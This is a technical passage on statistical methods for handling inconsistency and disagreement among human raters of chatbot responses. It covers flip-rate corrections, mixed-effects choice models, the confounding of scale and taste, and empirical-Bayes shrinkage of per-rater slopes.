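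All 44 cases were selected because their scores disagreed, so the percentages do not estimate how common each category is among ratings in general. The count leaves out identical repeats that raters scored consistently. Raters contradicted themselves most of the time if there were 60 repeats in total, but rarely if there were 600. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot provide base rates.

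Greetings, thanks and similar exchanges account for 18 of the 44 cases, and all 18 were coded as non-attitudes. So were 7 of the 8 cases about factual questions, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or specific tasks. The paper treats this pattern as support for the categories, but the coding made it likely, because a main test for a non-attitude was whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason for a preference. Only four cases involved contested values, the kind that matters most for value disagreement. The same person can also count more than once, as the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would supply three pairs.

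It's also unclear whether all of these ratings came from separate occasions. Some of the prompts are mid-conversation remarks that a person would be unlikely to type twice, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled." After the opening turn, PRISM displayed two responses from the same model, so if the model produced the same text twice, the rater may have scored both copies side by side. Giving them 91 and 50 would still be odd, but it would be weak evidence about whether preferences last from one day to the next. Where the repeats did come from separate conversations, the surrounding discussion or the competing responses could have changed which score was reasonable.

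### The same request in different words

Every rater in PluriHarms scored every prompt, so we can also compare each rater's scores for similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be the same request in different words. On these three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safeguards and a score of 0 to a reworded version.

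The three pairs behave quite differently:

| Request | Mean harm scores for the two wordings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safeguards | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs questions look consistent partly because their scores sit near the bottom of the scale. A rater who gives one wording a 5 can't score the other 30 points lower, and has no reason to score it 30 points higher. The app questions score near the middle, where ratings can move either way. Their averages are almost equal, so individual changes largely cancel out, as they would if they were noise.

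The reactor prompts do not fit that description, since their averages differ by 15 points. One version mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output. Either the wording pushed many raters in the same direction, or many of them saw a difference that the researchers did not. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper recommends independent validation.

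In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of animal cruelty. Raters scored that prompt more than 15 points higher in only 27.0% of cases. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 65.1%, and the supposedly milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher in 7.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as a sign of non-attitudes. That is plausible for the rater who gave the milder cruelty prompt 100 and the graphic one 6. It is less plausible for a pair about self-injury that differed mainly in whether the user mentioned wanting to avoid the risks, because a rater might reasonably distrust that assurance.

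A supplementary survey of 15 people adds little. Two reworded pairs of harm prompts produced an average shift of 17.7 points, and one of the shifts was statistically significant. Yet only two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more, and an average that large would normally require more people to shift that much.

### Does inconsistency change the majority verdict?

The filter that flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts used each rater's scores on similar prompts rather than repeated judgments of the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores.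 A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

A high ratio may come from noise, but it may also come from careful rating. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who scores them 20 and 80 may be responding to that difference. A rater who pays less attention to the details and gives every privacy prompt 90 gets a better consistency score.

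The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is biased toward leniency, but some of the correlation is probably an artifact of the bounded scale. On a 100-point scale, scores with a mean of 90 can have a standard deviation of at most 30, while scores with a mean of 50 can have one of up to 50. Strict raters who score most harmful prompts near 100 will therefore show little variation within those themes, even if their underlying judgments are just as noisy. Dividing by each rater's own expected variance corrects for raters who use a narrow range throughout, but not for those whose scores cluster near the top in some themes and spread out in others.

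The size of the effect is also uncertain. To imitate a typical dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them, although a developer who filtered the data would keep only the consistent half. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts, on which drawing from a random half of the raters would sometimes reverse the majority too. The number of reversals under random filtering would be a useful baseline.

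In the paper's mixed-effects model, the harm theme accounts for about half of the variance in the inconsistency ratio (0.036) and the rater for only 11% (0.008), with a residual of 0.026. Age, education, politics and the other personal characteristics in the model explained almost nothing. This suggests that sorting people into consistent and inconsistent raters misses much of the variation. If the same person is steady on one topic and erratic on another, removing that rater altogether would also discard their consistent ratings.

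### Does the noise average out?

Inconsistency may matter little when developers combine thousands of judgments, because independent errors cancel. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, provides some support for this. It repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and used each half to estimate the overall preference for each way of placing an advertisement. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not, so the pooled preferences are clearly not random.

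But Hönekopp's point about faces applies here too. An average can be highly reliable even when the individual judgments behind it barely agree, whether because of noise or stable disagreement. So the result is reassuring if a developer wants an average, but not if they want to learn what each person prefers.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging removes only random errors. If a wording makes most people see a request as more dangerous, the shift will appear in both halves of the data, and averaging won't remove it. This reply is sound in principle, and the 15-point difference between the reactor prompts could be an example. Their evidence that inconsistency itself pushes harm ratings down is weaker, given the limits of the scale.

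Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies, in response to the objection that a better statistical model could account for the noise. A developer should discard an answer with no preference behind it, but an answer that depends on wording still contains information about how the person judges that wording. They agree that such models exist, but one that gives each rater a separate error rate, for example, would treat both answers as the same kind of noise.

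Carelessness could also explain much of the inconsistency. The paper argues that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. Neither point rules out carelessness, since a person can pass a check and still rush through a greeting. Greetings make up much of the sample of 44, and for them, carelessness and having no preference would produce the same scores.

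Repeating items adds cost, but the paper argues that repeating even a small subset would be informative. It acknowledges that no one knows how common these problems are beyond the two datasets or how they affect trained models. It also accepts that human feedback may become less central as developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers.

### Recovering a rater's usual answer

When raters have labelled the same items more than once, an analyst can try to estimate how opinion would divide without the noise. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, while studying classifiers that detect toxic comments, misinformation and adult content. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they labelled the same item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the probability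 that any one answer differs from the primary label.

With two possible labels, a rater gives two different answers when exactly one of them is a flip, which has a probability of 2f(1 − f). If d is the observed rate of self-disagreement, solving for f gives

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

In the 80% camps, raters contradict themselves 32% of the time, and the formula correctly gives a flip rate of 20%. The flip rate is lower than the self-disagreement rate because a flip in either of a rater's two answers to the same question can make them disagree.

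The next step is to correct the split between labels for the flip rate, f. If a share p of raters chose a label, the estimated share with that primary label is (p − f)/(1 − 2f). For example, Gordon and colleagues estimate a flip rate of 0.176 for toxic-comment data in which about 60% of raters chose the majority label. The formula turns this 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, because random flips pull splits toward 50–50. The formula is undefined when f is 0.5, since raters who choose entirely at random have no primary label to recover.

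The correction can erase a real minority opinion. If 10% of raters call a comment toxic and the flip rate is 12%, the formula gives a negative share, which is replaced with zero. The method then counts all the dissent as error, even if those raters would give the same answer every time.

The toxic-comment dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contained 100,696 repeated judgments. Few people had judged the same comment more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly raters were divided and estimated one flip rate per group. The mean flip rate was 0.122. In a dataset of adult-content ratings, it was 0.054, which corresponds to retest agreement of about 90%.

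The disagreement that remained can be measured by scoring an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer. On the adult-content data, it matched 79.1% of the original labels and 79.5% of the estimated primary labels, so almost all the disagreement there appears to be stable. On the Jigsaw data, raters agreed with 71.0% of its toxic verdicts before the correction and 77.4% after it, so noise accounted for more of the disagreement there, though most of the disagreement remained.

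Pooling raters can make the estimated flip rate too low. Suppose half the raters always repeat their answers and the other half choose at random between two options, contradicting themselves 50% of the time. The overall contradiction rate is then 25%, from which the formula estimates a flip rate of 15%, but the true average flip rate is 25%. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail to reduce noise when consistency varies in this way.

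Gordon and colleagues tested their method on 2,662 cases in which a Jigsaw rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating the rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. The estimated flip rate was 0.112, close to the observed 0.101. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the ideal classifier's measured accuracy and its accuracy on the primary labels. They also note that a primary label can change over time, and that a rater who wavers may be content with either answer.

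For datasets with no repeats, they propose a substitute borrowed from recommender systems. A model predicts each person's labels from those of similar raters, and its errors serve as an estimate of the flip rate. On the Jigsaw data, this gave 0.163, compared with 0.122 from actual repeats. On the adult-content data, it gave 0.226, more than four times the 0.054 from repeats. One likely reason is that the model can predict a stable opinion only if other raters share it, so a person's consistent but unusual answers are counted as errors.

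## What changes when raters choose between two responses?

A choice shows which of two responses a rater preferred, but not by how much. Analysts therefore model the probability of each choice, usually with a mixed-effects logistic model, which combines effects that all raters share with random effects that vary by rater.

Suppose an analyst has measured how detailed and how cautious every response is. Write $x_{a1}$ for the detail of response a and $x_{a2}$ for its caution, and likewise for response b. The model for rater j is then

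$$\log\frac{P_j(a \succ b)}{P_j(b \succ a)} = \alpha_j + \beta_{j1}(x_{a1}-x_{b1}) + \beta_{j2}(x_{a2}-x_{b2}).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the rater prefers a to b. The logistic function converts these log-odds to a probability, just as it converts reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model. The slope $\beta_{j1}$ is the increase in the log-odds for each unit by which a is more detailed than b. Analysts usually treat each rater's slopes as a draw from a normal distribution. They estimate the average slopes, the variance of each slope, and the correlation between slopes, which shows whether raters who care more about detail also tend to care more about caution.

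As Liu and colleagues point out, a Bradley–Terry reward model that is linear in the features is a logistic regression on these same feature differences. It gives every rater the same slopes, whereas the mixed model lets the slopes vary by rater, as the subscript j indicates.

Psychologists were fitting such models long before chatbots. In *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (2001), Ulf Böckenholt extended Duncan Luce's 1959 model of one person's choices to a population of people who differ, and showed that standard multilevel software could fit the extended model. In *Two-level linear paired comparison models* (2002), Tsai and Böckenholt warned that the assumptions needed to estimate such a model limit how its parameters can be interpreted.

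Some current work uses feature differences but does not group choices by rater. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) predicts human votes in the ResearchQA dataset from differences in citations and other features, with a random effect for each of eight question fields. This model can show whether votes vary between fields, but not whether raters have different preferences.

### What a rater's intercept measures

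A rater's general leniency cancels out when they compare two responses, so this model has no term for it. The prompt's difficulty and the rater's age and politics also cancel out, unless they change a slope. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown (2010), in *Item Response Modeling of Paired Comparison and Ranking Data*, note that comparisons can greatly reduce response biases that affect a whole rating scale uniformly.

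The drawback is that choices show only relative preference. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make identical choices even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A developer with only choice data can't tell whether a rater thought the chosen response was good or just less bad than the other.

With leniency gone, the intercept $\alpha_j$ measures any remaining tendency to choose the response the analyst has labelled a. If a is always the response on the left, and responses are randomly assigned to sides, the intercept measures a habit of picking left or right. A rater with an intercept of 0.5 would pick the left-hand response 62% of the time when the two were equally good. Without randomisation, if a new model's response always appeared on the left, a rater who liked the new model would be hard to distinguish from one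 who liked the left side.

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) handle position well in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. In their main study, 455 listeners heard two synthetic voices speak the same line and chose one. The researchers played each comparison in one order to some listeners and in the reverse order to others, and their model includes an overall order bias and a separate one for each listener. It also includes each listener's view of each of the six speech systems, which is a rater-by-item interaction with systems as the items. Because listeners heard the same systems repeatedly, the researchers could estimate this interaction without measuring any features of the voices.

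An intercept can also represent taste if the analyst labels the responses by source instead of by position. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without that training. The researchers recorded whether each student chose the reasoning model's story, so a student's intercept represents a general leaning toward or away from such stories. On overall preference, one student chose them 36.7% of the time and another 80%.

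Position could still affect these results. The researchers randomised the order of the stories, but all seven students saw a given pair in the same order. If the students tended to choose the story on the left, the reasoning model would gain votes in some pairs and lose votes in others, and the statistical model would count this as a difference between pairs.

### Why the residual is always 3.29

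A logistic model has a residual, but the software doesn't estimate it. In the usual explanation, the rater has a private score for each response, a random disturbance shifts each score on each occasion, and the rater picks whichever response has the higher score at that moment. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two of them then follows a logistic distribution. The standard logistic distribution has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

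The number is a convention because the private score difference is on a latent scale, which nobody observes, and the data contain only its sign. Multiplying both the preferences and the disturbances by 10 would leave every choice unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a unit. If the disturbances are normal instead of logistic, the model is the one Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and analysts usually set its residual variance to 1.

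A quoted "between-rater share" for choices is usually a share of this latent variance. The story study fitted 18 models, one for each of six questions in each of three matchups between language models, with random intercepts for student and story pair. The median variance was 0.38 for students and 0.28 for pairs. In a fit with those two values and the fixed residual variance of 3.29, the total would be 3.95. Students would account for about 10% of it, pairs for 7% and the residual for 83%.

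The paper concludes that the reader matters more than the pair, because the variance between students was larger than the variance between pairs in 12 of the 18 fits. But both are small compared with the residual variance of 3.29, and the estimates are rough, since there were only seven students and the estimated variance between pairs was exactly zero in six fits. Because each student judged each pair only once, the residual includes students' stable tastes for particular stories as well as noise.

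The fixed residual also makes raw variances hard to compare between models. Suppose that, in units where the occasion noise has a variance of 3.29, raters' general leanings have a variance of 1 and their stable tastes for particular pairs have a variance of 3.29. A model that omits these tastes combines them with the noise, and rescales the total of 6.58 to the fixed residual of 3.29. This roughly halves the other variances, so the estimate for general leanings is about 0.5. If the same raters judge the pairs twice and the analyst adds the missing term, the estimate rises to 1. General leanings account for about 13% of the total variance in both models.

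When slopes vary across raters, there is no single between-rater share, because the share depends on how much the two responses differ. If the slope for detail has a variance of 1 across raters, and no other term in the model varies, the share is 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%, for two responses that differ by one unit of detail. For two responses that differ by three units, it is 9/(9 + 3.29), or 73%. A dataset with more varied responses will therefore produce a larger between-rater share from the same people.

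Raters' share of the latent variance also differs from their share of the variance in actual choices, which is the share that repeated choices reveal. A rater variance of 0.38 with no other random effects is 10% of the latent variance. It is about 8% of the variance in actual choices if a typical rater is equally likely to pick either response, and about 4% if a typical rater picks one response 90% of the time.

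### Strong preferences or consistent choices?

The more serious limitation concerns the slopes. Consider three raters:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for detail | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Slope for caution | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Probability of choosing a response with one more unit of detail | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Probability of choosing a response with one more unit of caution | 27% | 38% | 88% |

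Ana and Ben would each accept two extra units of caution to gain one unit of detail, so they favour the same response in any pair, but Ben chooses it less reliably. Chloe dislikes detail and wants caution.

Ben may care about detail half as much as Ana does, or he may care just as much but make choices with twice as much noise. Each slope is a product, $\beta_{jk} = c_j w_{jk}$, where $w_{jk}$ is the strength of rater j's preference for feature k and $c_j$ is the rater's consistency, which falls as the noise grows. Ben's slopes could come from preferences of (1, −0.5) and a consistency of 1, or from preferences of (2, −1) and a consistency of 0.5. Both predict the same probability for every possible choice, so no number of choices would distinguish them.

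Yet the difference between Ana and Ben counts as slope variance. With only the two of them, the slope variance is 0.25 for detail and 0.06 for caution. Adding Chloe raises these figures to 1.56 and 1.72. An analyst who treated all slope variance as value disagreement would find disagreement even if every rater were like either Ana or Ben, who may hold identical values.

Economists call variation in $c_j$ "scale heterogeneity" and variation in the relative sizes of the $w_{jk}$ "taste heterogeneity". Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale heterogeneity as variation in how strongly people respond to factors outside the model. Another possible explanation for Ben is therefore that he decides mostly on humour, which nobody measured, and does so quite reliably. Retest agreement could reveal this, because he would repeat his choices. It would not separate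 weak preferences from frequent slips, since both would make him contradict himself.

If a developer only wants to give each person their favourite response, the ambiguity about Ben hardly matters, because he and Ana should get the same one. It matters when the developer pools their judgments. Some people would accept giving Ben less influence if he cares less than Ana, but if he cares as much and answers more erratically, reducing his influence penalises him for being inconsistent.

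### The attempt to separate scale from taste

Around 2010, several researchers who study consumer and travel choices tried to estimate differences in people's tastes separately from differences in their consistency. Their generalised multinomial logit model gives each person random tastes and multiplies them all by a random consistency factor. The tastes typically follow a normal distribution and the consistency factor a lognormal one, which allows only positive values. The model often fitted better than one with normally distributed tastes alone, and some researchers took this as evidence that people differ in consistency.

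Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this conclusion was mistaken. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one produces a skewed distribution with long tails. If people's slopes have that shape for any reason, the product will fit better than a normal distribution, so the better fit shows only that the slopes aren't normal.

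They demonstrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who picked between two travel routes that differed in time and cost. The table shows how well five models fitted these choices. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and the last column gives the estimated standard deviation of the logarithm of consistency.

| Distribution of tastes | Separate consistency term? | Log-likelihood | Spread of consistency |
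|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | No | −9,654.0 | – |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | −9,347.3 | 2.08 |
| Lognormal, correlated | No | −9,326.7 | – |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | Yes | −9,326.5 | 1.86 |
| Lognormal, correlated | Yes | −9,323.9 | 0.12 |

With normal tastes, the consistency term improves the fit by 307 points, but this large improvement doesn't establish that consistency varies between people. The product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so the last three models describe the same set of possible slopes. They fit almost equally well, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences to simulation error. Yet the estimated spread in consistency is large in one of these models and indistinguishable from zero in another, so the estimate depends on how the analyst wrote the model.

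Hess and Train explain the same problem through correlations. High consistency makes all of a person's slopes larger in magnitude, so variation in consistency across people makes the slopes correlate. But slopes can also correlate for other reasons. In their example, appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing want only the rebate. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine these two patterns with any variation in consistency, and the choices provide no way to separate them. The usual generalised logit model uses a single parameter to capture all sources of correlation, so its "scale parameter" does not measure only scale.

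Hess and Train advise letting all the slopes vary and correlate freely, without claiming to have separated differences in scale from differences in taste. Simpler models are sometimes adequate. Hess and Train cite a comparison on ten datasets in which different restrictions suited different datasets, so an analyst has to test them each time. Forcing the slopes to be uncorrelated doesn't remove scale differences from the data, and can make tastes look more varied than they are.

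Research on language models also uses scale-only models. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that give each rater a "rationality" parameter, which multiplies a reward function that all raters share. They object that one number per rater is too restrictive, because a rater may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Hess and Rose's argument suggests a further problem. If the shared reward has Ana's slopes, Ana gets a rationality of 1 and Ben gets 0.5. If detail and caution vary independently, Chloe will usually choose the response with the lower reward, so her best-fitting value is negative. A method that allows only positive values would push her value toward zero, the value for a rater who chooses at random, so her settled disagreement would look like noise.

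### What choices can still show

Consistency is always positive, so it can stretch or shrink a rater's slopes but can't reverse their signs or change their ratios. Chloe's slopes therefore can't be a noisier version of Ana's. Analysts have only estimates of the slopes, so a weak preference can appear to have the wrong sign by chance, but the distinction doesn't depend on separating scale from taste.

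Girard and colleagues use this fact in a formal test. Half of their listeners chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would rather talk to. If the two groups differed only in how consistently they chose, the estimated strengths of the six speech systems would differ by a common factor. The test rejected this hypothesis (p < 0.001). One system, Rime, fell from a 68% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness to 49% on preference. Taken by itself, that fall could be explained by lower consistency, which pulls every probability toward 50%. But lower consistency would also have pulled down Cartesia, which was almost tied with Rime on human-likeness and did not change significantly. Deepgram also fell from 55% to 40%, and a change in consistency cannot move a probability across 50%.

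The same test could compare two raters or two groups if each had made enough choices. Ana's slopes would be proportional to Ben's but not to Chloe's.

The story study claims that disagreement among the students reflects different priorities. Students chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities, and the researchers ran a separate regression for each student to see which qualities predicted the overall choice. Two students had high weights on several qualities. The paper describes this as a more balanced strategy, but a student who chose more consistently would also have higher weights on all the qualities. Two others relied relatively more on engagement and authenticity, which is better evidence of different priorities, although each regression estimates six numbers from only 60 choices.

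The paper also notes that most students' overall choices agreed well with their choices on at least one quality, which wouldn't happen if they had answered at random. But the students gave these answers together on one page, so the agreement doesn't show that they would choose the same story again. All seven students agreed on three pairs, but this adds little, because coin tosses would produce about one such pair in 60.

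### Information from outside the choices

Hess and Rose suggest estimating consistency by linking it to measured characteristics of the person or task, or by modeling it jointly with another measurement, such as how engaged people were with the survey. A model in which preferences enter non-linearly could also remove the confounding, but they note that researchers rarely use one.

Ratings of preference strength could help an analyst estimate each rater's noise, but raters may use the rating categories differently. In the models that Cattelan reviews, a rater's answer changes from "slightly better" to "much better" when the latent difference crosses a threshold. If everyone had the same thresholds, the analyst could estimate each rater's noise from how widely their answers scattered across the categories. But Cattelan notes that people may use only some of the categories and that thresholds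 can vary between people, much like the differences in scale use that Raj describes. If Ben rarely answers "much better", he may have weak preferences or may avoid strong words.

An "undecided" option might help a little in distinguishing weak preferences from carelessness. In *Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments* (2001), Böckenholt models comparisons in which judges can prefer either item or say they are indifferent. A rater with weak preferences might choose "undecided" more often than a careless rater would, though raters may also differ in how willing they are to admit indifference.

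Anchor items are pairs on which the analyst has good reason to think all raters have equally strong preferences, such as a correct answer and a clearly wrong one. If Ana picks the better response in these pairs 95% of the time and Ben picks it 81% of the time, their log-odds are about 2.9 and 1.5. Ben's consistency is then about half of Ana's, which would fully explain his smaller slopes. This requires enough anchor judgments to estimate both percentages, and it assumes that Ben is as inconsistent on contested pairs as he is on anchors. The anchors also can't be too easy. Girard and colleagues included checks in which one voice told listeners to choose it. Such checks can catch people who aren't listening but can't measure finer differences in consistency.

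Response times are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a quick answer can come from carelessness or from a clear preference. Hess and Train cite a 2015 study by Tobias Börger that tested whether fast responses are more random. They object to such estimates when the model also has a random consistency term, because the estimated effect will include any differences in taste that are correlated with speed. In the story study, the fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. The researchers kept the fastest student's answers because the student was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Removing those answers changed the reasoning models' share of the votes by at most 1.9 percentage points on any question.

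## How are rater-specific slopes estimated?

PRISM participants rarely judged the same responses, so an analyst can't estimate a rater-by-item interaction from their ratings. But the analyst can still compare raters who share no items if every response is measured on a common scale, such as its length or a reward model's score. The analyst estimates each rater's slope, which is how many points their rating rises when that measurement rises by one unit, and compares the slopes across raters.

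A slope captures only the part of a rater's taste that follows the chosen measurement. If the measurement is length, the slope doesn't show whether the rater likes jokes. If the measurement is the score from a reward model trained on everyone's judgments, the slope shows how closely the rater follows the average taste. A rater with a zero slope is indifferent to what the reward model rewards, and a rater with a negative slope tends to prefer what it penalises. A steep slope may come from strong agreement with the reward model or from the rater using more of the scale.

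Raj estimates rater-specific slopes with PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage). "Empirical Bayes" means first using data from all the raters to estimate how much they differ, then using that result to improve the estimates for each rater. PEBS comes from a single-author 2026 workshop paper, and some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent with one another.

### A line for each rater

PEBS starts with a straight line for each rater. If $s_{ji}$ is the score that rater j gives response i, and $r_{ji}$ is the reward model's score for that response, then

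$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j + \beta_j r_{ji} + \varepsilon_{ji}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the rater's offset, $\beta_j$ is the slope and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is the error, the difference between the actual score and the line. (Raj's paper swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$.) An ordinary regression on one rater's scores finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Raj subtracts the average reward score of each rater's responses from the individual reward scores, so the offset equals the average score the rater gave. In PRISM, the offset therefore depends on the rater's leniency and the quality of the responses they received. The error term includes within-rater noise and any stable preference that the reward model's score doesn't reflect.

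The reward scores come from a 7-billion-parameter language model that Raj trained on PRISM preferences pooled across raters. Raj used data from 1,113 participants for training and held out another 278 for testing. Most of the people whose slopes PEBS estimates were therefore in the training data, which could make their ratings follow the reward scores more closely than a new person's would. Comparing their slopes with those of the 278 test participants would show how much this matters.

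### How much of the spread in slopes is real?

Even if all raters had the same true slope, their estimated slopes would differ because each estimate comes from a limited number of noisy scores. The sampling variance of a slope measures how much the estimate would vary if the rater produced new scores with fresh errors:

$$V_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j \operatorname{Var}_j(r)}.$$

The slope estimate is more precise when the error variance σ² is small, when the rater has given many ratings (large $n_j$), and when the reward scores of the rated responses vary widely. For example, 50 ratings of responses with almost equal reward scores provide little information about a rater's slope.

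The variance of the estimated slopes across raters is, on average, the true slope variance plus the mean sampling variance. PEBS therefore estimates the true variance by subtraction:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{variance of the estimated slopes} - \text{mean of the } V_j.$$

This is a method-of-moments estimate. The method sets a quantity calculated from the data equal to its expected value and solves for the unknown, much as the mean-squares method does for variance components. For example, if the estimated slopes have a variance of 40 and their mean sampling variance is 16, the estimated variance of the true slopes is 24.

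*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) applies the same subtraction to the effects of 86 elementary schools on test scores, estimated separately for each grade. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121, in units of the standard deviation of students' scores. After the subtraction, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.109.

Like a variance component, the result can be negative, in which case PEBS sets it to zero and gives every rater the same slope. On PRISM, the estimates were well above zero, at 26.2 for slopes and 115.7 for offsets, although the paper elsewhere gives the fitted slope variance as 23.2. To check the estimates, Raj also estimated both variances by REML, and the results differed by 3.5% for slopes and 11.1% for offsets. Variances of 26.2 and 115.7 correspond to standard deviations of about 5 points per unit of reward for raters' slopes and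 about 11 points for their offsets. Raj argues that the slope differences mostly reflect values, but the subtraction alone can't show this.

If the estimated sampling variances are too small, subtracting them leaves some noise in the estimate of true differences. Hull and Kolesár warn that conventional standard errors are too small when a regression estimates many parameters from limited data, because the fitted lines follow the noise and shrink the residuals. To correct this, they estimate each observation's error variance with a regression that leaves that observation out.

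The formula for $V_j$ also assumes independent errors, which may not hold in PRISM. If a participant finds a whole conversation annoying, its scores may all be low, and ten such scores contain less information than ten from separate conversations. The formula then understates the sampling variance. For grouped data, Hull and Kolesár leave out a whole group instead of a single observation. In PRISM, each group would be a conversation.

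Raj's formula also uses the same error variance for every rater, so it understates the uncertainty in a careless rater's slope and overstates it for a careful rater. These mistakes may largely cancel in the average that PEBS subtracts, but they still affect how it treats each rater.

### Shrinking one rater's slope

Once PEBS has an estimate of the true slope variance, it combines each rater's own slope with the population average. The weight on the rater's own slope is

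$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}, \qquad \beta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j \hat\beta_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{pop}}.$$

Shrinkage pulls a noisy slope estimate toward the population average, more strongly when the rater gave little data. Suppose Dana has rated eight responses and has an estimated slope of 18, while the population average is 10. The variance of true slopes across raters is 24, the error variance is 576 and the variance of Dana's reward scores is 1. The sampling variance of her slope is 576/(8 × 1) = 72, so the weight on her own estimate is 24/(24 + 72) = 0.25. Her shrunk slope is 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.

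PEBS shrinks the offset in the same way. Suppose Dana's average score is 80, the population average is 64, and true offsets vary across raters with a variance of 120. The sampling variance of her average is also 72, so the weight on her own average is 120/(120 + 72), or 0.625, and her shrunk offset is 74. For a response with a reward one unit above her usual level, her own line predicts a score of 98, the population line predicts 74, and the shrunk line predicts 86.

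Dana's slope would have a weight of 0.5 with 24 ratings and 0.75 with 72. If her estimated slope stayed at 18, the shrunk values would be 14 and 16.

A slope estimated from a rater's eight ratings alone has an expected squared error of 72. Using the population slope instead gives an expected squared error of 24, which is the true variance between raters. The shrunk slope's expected squared error is 18. With so little data, shrinkage is therefore much more accurate than using the rater's own slope, but only slightly more accurate than using the population slope for everyone.

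These are averages over raters, and shrinkage can make the estimates worse for people with unusual preferences. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage increases a person's expected squared error, compared with using their own estimate, when their true value is more than $\sqrt{2 + V_j/\tau^2}$ standard deviations from the mean. For a rater with eight ratings, this threshold is about 2.2 standard deviations, so shrinkage would increase the expected error for raters whose true slope is above 21 or below −1. Raters with true slopes below −1 prefer what the reward model scores low.

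Shrunk slopes are also unsuitable for measuring how much raters differ, because they vary less than the true slopes. If everyone in Dana's population had 72 ratings, their estimated slopes would have a variance of 32 and their shrunk slopes a variance of 18, while the true variance is 24. Hull and Kolesár found the same pattern among elementary schools, where the shrunk effects had a standard deviation of 0.097 and the true effects an estimated 0.109. An analyst measuring disagreement between raters should report the method-of-moments estimate instead.

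### When precise raters differ from imprecise ones

The shrinkage formula assumes that a rater's true slope is unrelated to how precisely the analyst can measure it. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, shows how shrinkage can mislead when such an assumption fails, using estimates of how often children from poor Black families in different US neighbourhoods grow up to have high incomes. Neighbourhoods with few such families had noisier estimates but tended to have better outcomes, so standard shrinkage pulled their estimates toward an average that was too low for them. For a few of the measures Chen examined, choosing neighbourhoods by their shrunk estimates was worse than choosing by the raw ones.

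Something similar could happen with raters. PEBS pulls estimates most strongly toward the average for people who give few ratings, and these people may be less interested in the task or may come from groups that the dataset represents poorly. Raj raises the second possibility and recommends checking how the method affects minority raters when unusual views matter.

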